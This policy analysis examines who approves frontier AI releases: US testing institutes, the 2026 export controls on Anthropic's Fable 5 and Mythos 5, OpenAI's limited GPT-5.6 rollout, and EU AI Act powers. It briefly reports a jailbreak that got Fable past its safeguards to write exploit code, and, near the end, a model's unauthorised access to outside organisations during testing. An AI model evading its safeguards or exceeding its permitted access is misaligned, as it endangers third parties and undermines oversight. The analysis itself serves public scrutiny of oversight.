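The problem is worse when government test results stay private, because the public then has to trust both the company and the institute that did the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the same objection applies to unpublished tests. CAISI's independence is also in some doubt. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials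 had asked CAISI staff to report informally to an office of the White House (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). CAISI is also industry's main point of contact in the government, and part of its job is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These duties may make it awkward for CAISI to publish bad news about an American company.

The candour argument is a good reason to deny some testers the power to refuse a release, but it does not show that nobody outside the developer should have that power. The Pentagon already separates testing from approval. Its testing office has no general veto, and other officials decide whether to buy the weapon. AISI and CAISI report to governments that do not decide whether a model is released, and the developer's chief executive makes that decision with or without a good report.

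### The five questions applied to government testing

AISI and CAISI cannot refuse a release or attach conditions to one. Both see some of the evidence, which can be very good, but the developer chooses which models to submit and can stop submitting them. The institutes write their own tests but do not set a pass mark for the public. The classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 determines which models the order covers, not how much risk is acceptable.

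Nobody at either institute accepts the remaining risk. An evaluator who reports that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts is responsible for the accuracy of that result. After AISI tested Astra, responsibility for the remaining risk stayed with OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designated.

The published test report for a particular release is still worth finding. It should show which version the institute tested, whether the safeguards were on, which dangers it looked for and whether the testing came before or after release. If the only evidence of the test is a sentence in the developer's announcement, a reader can conclude that the developer gave an institute access but can tell very little about what the institute found.

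## When the US government has blocked or restricted a model

The US government's testers cannot stop a release, but the Commerce Department can. On 12 June 2026 it used export-control law to require a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI limited a new model to about 20 customers at the government's request, and nobody has published a legal order for that restriction.

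### What the June executive order offers developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned limited release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not require the developer to wait for a result or to act on one.

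Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This prevents officials from using section 3 to create a licensing system, but it does not stop them from using powers they have under other laws, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used an older power of that kind.

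### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable was open to everyone, while Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before release and "received its approval to deploy it" (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). If the government did approve the release, that approval lasted three days.

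The trouble began with a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the government's calls to Anthropic said that the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic said that the government gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

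Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. American citizens could still use both models under the rule, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

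On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

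That day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to the letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The controls on Fable remained for another four days.

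The version with weaker safeguards therefore became available again first. This order makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the model, because it could examine a list of 100 institutions but not the general public. Semafor had earlier reported that officials were concerned Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

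Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly too, its technical view does not explain why Lutnick blocked Fable and then released it.

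### Who chose the first customers for GPT-5.6?

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model.

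OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, went to roughly 20 customers, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported. Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list:

- OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".
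- Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed government clearance, and that in practice OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback.
- The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general launch after CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI announced that the launch would follow two days later. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

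This probably described OpenAI's legal position accurately, since the company called its cooperation voluntary and no public order obliged it to submit names. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the controls arrived. OpenAI therefore had good reason to treat a request from the same administration as more than advice.

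The official's statement does not fit Anthropic's case. From 12 to 30 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave a foreigner access to Fable, and threatened prosecution if it did not. The White House avoids the word "approve", but Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

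### The July clearinghouse and the unpublished framework

The executive order had also called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. The administration launched it in mid-July as "Gold Eagle". That part of the order does not address who may use a new model. But *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* recounts that a source told CNBC the White House would use the clearinghouse to decide which companies could have access, and that one source said future early releases would need explicit government approval of the partners. The sources were anonymous, and the White House again denied that it approves releases.

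The voluntary testing framework was due on 1 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, a White House official said the government had met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The day after an August meeting with large technology companies, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that cheaper open models would be exempt. A check before release matters more for an open model because the developer cannot recall it, though an exemption spares small developers a burden and cheaper models may be less dangerous.

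In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read it but the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer could not prepare for a review whose rules only its biggest competitors had seen. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

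Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model, in consultation with other officials. In October the Federation of American Scientists objected that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch an error. The order explicitly gives the director only the power to set the standard. It lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model is covered, but doesn't name the official who answers.

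Combining the two jobs matters more because developers, unlike drug companies, cannot read the standard or challenge decisions in court. The NSA director's threshold has no published criteria, and the order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A threshold that is too high is more worrying than one that is too low, because a dangerous model could escape review without outsiders knowing. A low threshold is little burden to developers while the scheme is voluntary, since they can decline to take part.

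The Federation would have federally funded research centres check the assessments, because those centres do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. OpenAI had raised a related concern about the NSA in June. Its representative Chris Lehane favoured CAISI as the evaluator and said the new benchmarking process might cause confusion about how closely the NSA would scrutinise models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

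### Releases from September to December

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme, and paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were due to follow within days. The government examined the model beforehand, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that officials had not raised anything the company needed to change.

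Brockman's remark shows that the government raised no objection that he knew of, or none that he chose to mention, but not that anyone approved the release. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) says, "No approval was withheld because none was on offer." Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not, yet neither outlet describes a government-vetted customer list like the one in June. Either the new framework had made the process smoother or the government was satisfied with Astra's safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell which because the framework is secret.

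The government continued to influence access after the summer, as with the White House's September request about the UK's testers. Anthropic also kept limiting its strongest models to selected organisations, doing so with Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

It is harder to establish who set those limits. Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model in April, two months before the executive order, so a short customer list does not by itself show that the government ordered the restriction. The June directive appears to be the only publicly known export-control order against an AI model. But the Commerce Department sends such orders privately, and this one became public because Anthropic announced it.

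### The law behind the June letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can send one to tell a particular company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. BIS has used such letters fairly often to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), they usually concern particular trading partners, and a restriction on every foreigner was unprecedented.

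Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions cited in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

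Neither provision clearly fits Lutnick's order. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets for emerging-technology controls. The second provision covers a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to a user in Canada. Lutnick's best explanation would be that Anthropic could not reliably tell a Canadian lawyer from a Russian intelligence officer using a false name. That would justify stricter identity checks more easily than a ban on foreigners whose identity Anthropic already knew, such as its own employees.

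The deeper dispute is whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, because the recipient gets the technology itself. But someone who uses Fable only sends questions to Anthropic's computers and receives answers, while the weights stay on those computers.

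BIS's past opinions support the view that remote access to a model is not an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule distinguished "potential access" to technology from its release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not already cover it.

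One of the government's two plausible replies is that access could let a rival extract the technology through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the regulations still exclude that version from the deemed-export rule.

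The other reply treats the model's answers as the export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. An answer that helped someone build tools for a cyberattack might therefore qualify. This argument doesn't require the weights to move, but it supports a ban only on dangerous answers. To justify blocking the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest. Lutnick's letter also imposed its controls on the models and did not identify any dangerous outputs.

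A court might have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case after access returned. As a result, no judge ruled on the department's power. The developer would have strong arguments against another letter from Lutnick, but it would still face penalties if it ignored the letter and lost in court.

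### Was there a good reason to act?

The government's case rests on how hard the damage would be to undo. Lutnick wrote that he feared use by foreign military intelligence. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. He also said that Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the best general argument for moving quickly, which is that nobody can take back a capability after it has spread. Officials who wait for proof that a model gives attackers something new may not get it until after an attack.

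Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, thought the facts did not support the order. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that was absent from other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

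Stamos and the government may have been answering different questions. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting only models that add to what attackers can already do and restricting any model with a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Under the first approach, the order achieved little, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could use Kimi instead. Under the second, Kimi's availability doesn't matter, but the government should have restricted the other models with that capability as well, and it didn't restrict GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older models.

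The dispute is over whether the jailbreak exposed more than the behaviour in Amazon's report. Administration officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic maintains that it revealed no abilities specific to Mythos and reached only routine defensive work, which the filters blocked as a precaution. The government has not published a technical evaluation to support its version, and the public evidence favours Anthropic and Stamos on this particular technique. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a safeguard that fails once may fail again. But that is true of every frontier model, and Anthropic warned that such a standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

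Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was choosing, company by company, who could have the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection would stand even if the security concern were correct, because an official who can refuse access without published criteria can also favour an ally or punish a critic. It was plausible that the government was punishing Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But the White House also asked for limits on GPT-5.6, and a source told Axios that it did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. That suggests the concern was not only about Anthropic.

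OpenAI complied with the request but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. A restriction meant to keep a hacking tool from attackers does also delay a hospital or bank that wants to find its own flaws before attackers do. But the objection is weaker for a two-week delay than for a six-month one, and the approved partners could start work during the delay.

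One difficulty was that the government had few options between doing nothing and an order that took both models offline. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country lacks both a standard way to evaluate these risks and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. An official with a wider range of powers could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique by a fixed date, and ordered a shutdown only if the company failed to do so. The annex to the 26 June letter was another intermediate measure, but Lutnick introduced it two weeks after the models had gone offline.

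### How close did the government come to being an approver?

The answers to the five questions differ for the three arrangements.

| | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Framework under the executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Required for foreign users from 12 June, with exceptions for Mythos from 26 June | Not required by any public order, though reports describe approval of customers | Not required |
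| Evidence | Amazon's report, then tests of the safeguards by CAISI | Tests by CAISI, with OpenAI's experts on hand | Access to the model, if the developer offers it |
| Standard | None published | None published | A classified threshold for which models to examine, with no public test of what is safe |
| Refusal | Yes, backed by criminal and civil penalties, on disputed legal authority | Only by informal pressure | No |
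| Acceptor | Lutnick, at most for a narrow risk | Nobody on the public record | Nobody |

The export controls came closest to outside approval, although Lutnick imposed them three days after Fable's release. Once they were in place, Anthropic could not offer Fable to the world again without the government's consent, and the government used this power to obtain new safeguards and promises. The Commerce Department was in effect the approving authority for Fable's return for 18 days.

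The department did not have the same role in Fable's original release, and it has no general duty to examine the next model. It also never announced its requirements, so Anthropic had to discover them through negotiation. Another developer cannot safely assume that the same filter and commitments would be enough for its own model.

### Did lifting the controls accept the remaining risk?

Lutnick's letter of 26 June meets part of the definition of a risk acceptance. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," he wrote, before allowing trusted partners to use Mythos 5. This was a dated decision by a named official, and it covered a particular model and a list of permitted users.

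But in the letter, the department assessed only one kind of danger. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with the wrong users. Diversion risks do not include an approved user making a mistake, the model helping with a biological weapon, or the model breaking into someone else's network while doing an ordinary task.

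Lutnick also did not say how much risk remained with the safeguards he found "appropriate" in place. The passages of the letter quoted in the press include no probability, no rating like those the military uses, and no promise to take responsibility for the harm if the safeguards fail. The letter is best read as a judgment about one risk, for about 100 institutions, that does not accept responsibility for that risk.

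The 30 June letter gives even less support to the idea that the government accepted Fable's risk. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement in return for Anthropic's commitments, but kept the right to bring it back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This condition does not rule out acceptance, since an official who accepts a risk may later reconsider. But the commitments all describe what Anthropic will do. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for restoring the controls and offers no hearing or appeal. The firm represented Legion, so it had an interest in the dispute, but the letter's wording supports its description of the outcome as a conditional reprieve.

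Lutnick's second decision was like the FDA lifting a clinical hold, which allows a drug trial to proceed but doesn't approve the drug for sale. He withdrew his department's objection, and Anthropic then chose to put Fable back on the market.

Lutnick's post on X, in which he wrote that the department had worked to "approve" Fable, is the best evidence for the opposite view. Anthropic also described the Mythos decision as an approval, writing that it had restored access after "the US government’s approval on June 26". Lutnick could have turned the Fable approval into a risk acceptance by adding a few sentences. For instance, he could have written that the new filter might miss up to 1% of attempts to use the reported technique, that testers might have missed other jailbreaks, and that he judged this tolerable for a public release and would answer for the decision. Without such a statement,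 responsibility for Fable's remaining risk stayed with the two officials whom Anthropic's policy names, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

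## Whether the EU AI Act makes the Commission an approver

Lutnick forced Fable off the market with an export law that Congress had not written with AI models in mind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a power designed for AI models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to restrict a frontier model, or have it withdrawn or recalled, under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. But the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and can release the model in Europe without the Commission's consent.

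### Which models count

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and so could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

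The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may arrive months before release. The developer can use the notice to argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. That decision can come before release, but it only settles which duties apply, and a developer whose argument fails can still release the model.

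The rules apply when a company places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A model offered only to American organisations, as Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 in September, would probably fall outside them. A guide by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, suggests that the developer might still be covered if an American customer built the model into a product and sold that product in Europe, though no court has confirmed this.

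The rules don't apply to most people who modify somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become responsible as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Someone who downloads an open model and trains it to ignore its safeguards would normally need far less than that. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released, but these rules don't require anyone to assess the risk of the altered copy.

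### The duties, and the code that most developers follow

The provider of a model with systemic risk, meaning the company that develops it and markets it under its own name, has four extra duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
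- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

An open-source licence does not remove any of these duties. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission with sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Act does not set a level of systemic risk above which a model may not be released.

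Most of the companies concerned meet the duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted at the AI Office's request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reported in May that its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed. In 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter.

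Developers that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties. They must show the Commission that they meet them by other adequate means, and Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Signing does not guarantee compliance with the law, because the Code provides that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". But the Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, which makes the Code's rule on acceptable risk the most important one in practice.

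### Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Under the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company lists the systemic risks that its model could pose before releasing it. The list must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company then tests the model, works out how each kind of harm could happen and estimates the risk.

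The company then compares the results with acceptance criteria it wrote beforehand in its safety framework. For most risks, these criteria are tiers of model capability, which must be measurable. The company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests, and assess the overall risk as well as each individual one. Assessing the overall risk fills a gap in many company frameworks, which rate risks one at a time.

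If the company finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise, it must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. In this loop of risk treatment, described in the first section, the company itself writes the criteria, runs or commissions the tests, applies the criteria and decides whether to go ahead.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that writing the criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. The Code makes such adjustments harder but does not forbid them. A company that changes its framework must record how and why in a changelog and show the AI Office the new version within five business days. It could still start rewriting its framework weeks before a release, as OpenAI did before Astra, if it gave its reasons and met its legal duties.

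The Code also suggests that its drafters did not expect any government to approve releases. A company's framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, other than through independent evaluations. A company could truthfully answer that no government has any influence. This description would be most useful to European readers in a case like the limited release of GPT-5.6.

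The Code requires four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must describe in its framework who holds each. Because this requirement was unclear, the European Commission published a study of how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which gives companies a checklist. People at the company hold all four responsibilities, so the Code helps outsiders find out which executives manage the risk but does not produce a signed acceptance from anyone outside the company.

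### Does a release have to wait for a reply?

The EU AI Act does not make the Commission an approver. The AI Office receives two main documents from a company but does not have to approve either. The first to arrive is the framework, which covers all of the company's models. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing the model, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The AI Office should therefore have the framework about a week before release, even if the company acts on the last permitted day.

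The second document is the model report, which explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable. Under the Code's reporting commitment, the company must submit the report by the time it places the model on the market. It can submit the full version up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The AI Office may therefore not see the full report until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

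A company that submits a report does not have to wait for a reply from the AI Office, which is not required to send one. The two-week gap before release concerns the framework, not the report on the model, so it does not work like the FDA's 30 days to object to a clinical trial.

In practice the AI Office learns more than this minimum. The European Commission has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025, and one of its pages describes them as its "first tool of choice". A developer that expected trouble could raise a difficult release in one of these dialogues and wait for a reaction. But doing so would be voluntary, and the public would have no record of what the officials knew or said.

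### What the Commission can do once it is worried

The European Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider complies with the Act, according to its *Article 91* page. If the information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page, whereas the UK's testers have no such right.

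The third part is the power to act on the model. The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, add safeguards, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on restriction and recall does not repeat that condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A developer's lawyer would probably argue that a recall, being more drastic, needs evidence at least as strong.

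The Commission's requests are stronger than the word suggests, because a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's guide lists three other grounds for a fine with the same maximum: breaching the Act's rules, failing to supply correct information, and refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for the last two, but Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for all four.

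The Act also gives providers the procedural protections of the EU's general law on product checks, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under that law, an authority must give its reasons and allow a company at least ten working days to respond before deciding, except in an emergency. Anthropic had no such hearing before the US export controls took effect.

### One release, from notification to recall

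Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model to run ordinary office tasks, and the model later breaks into a European firm's network while doing one of them. The table counts days from when the company learns that training will pass 10^25 operations. The deadlines up to day 141 come from the Act and the Code, but the release date is assumed. The later events are invented, but they follow the legal time limits.

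| Day | What happens | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company learns that the model will cross the threshold | Nothing, since it does not know yet |
| 14 | Last day to notify the Commission | Start a dialogue. Whether its formal powers already apply is uncertain |
| 42 | Last day to confirm the framework | The same |
| 49 | Last day to give the AI Office the framework | Object to the criteria, but not withhold consent |
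| 115 | The company determines that the remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing to sign or refuse |
| 120 | Release in Europe; the model report is due | **First day on which all its powers clearly apply** |
| 141 | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepts a delay | Read the complete report |
| 150 | The model breaks into the firm's network | Demand information as soon as it hears of the incident |
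| 152–165 | The company's first incident report is due, depending on severity | Evaluate the model |
| 170 | The Scientific Panel sends a qualified alert | Start considering the alert |
| 184 | Last day to decide whether to use its powers after the alert | Tell the company that it intends a recall |
| 198 | The company's ten working days to respond end | Request the recall |

The model in this example stays on the market for 78 days, 48 of them after the break-in. The Commission could move much faster, because it does not have to wait for an alert or hold a dialogue with the company, and it could skip the ten-day hearing in an emergency. It could also move far more slowly, because the two-week limit after an alert applies only to deciding whether to act, not to finishing an evaluation.

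The Code sets the deadlines for reporting incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, update the report every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

The Act is unclear on whether the Commission could stop the release before day 120, and no court has decided the point. The duty to notify binds a "provider" before release, so the Act already treats the developer as a provider at that stage, and a request under Article 93 to "restrict" a model's availability could perhaps apply to a planned launch. But elsewhere the Act lets national authorities "prohibit or restrict" the sale of a dangerous AI system, while Article 93 uses only "restrict", which suggests that the legislators had in mind models already on sale.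 Even if a court sided with the Commission, the Commission could object to a launch, but a company that heard no objection could still release its model without asking for approval.

A recall would also be much less effective if the company had published the weights, because people could keep the copies they downloaded between day 120 and day 198.

### The first requests and the planned investigations

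The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the developers. The Commission asked how they prevent people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

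These requests did not suspend any release. OpenAI launched Astra about a week later.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about two sets of incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face break-in, and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about losses of control over models.

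On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission did not confirm this. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had publicly confirmed using only its mildest power, the request for information, against either company.

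### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The planned investigations may depend on whether the Act applies to the incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release. Under one of its recitals, the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models that a company uses before release only for research, development and prototyping. In October, lawyers questioned whether the Commission had jurisdiction, because both sets of incidents took place during testing. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

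The Commission has several possible answers, some stronger than others. It could argue that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions" and that the networks the models broke into were real. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

It could also rely on the Code, which both companies signed. Signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. However, the European Commission has written that the Code does not create new obligations or extend existing ones, so if the Act exempts a test, the Code cannot make that test subject to the law.

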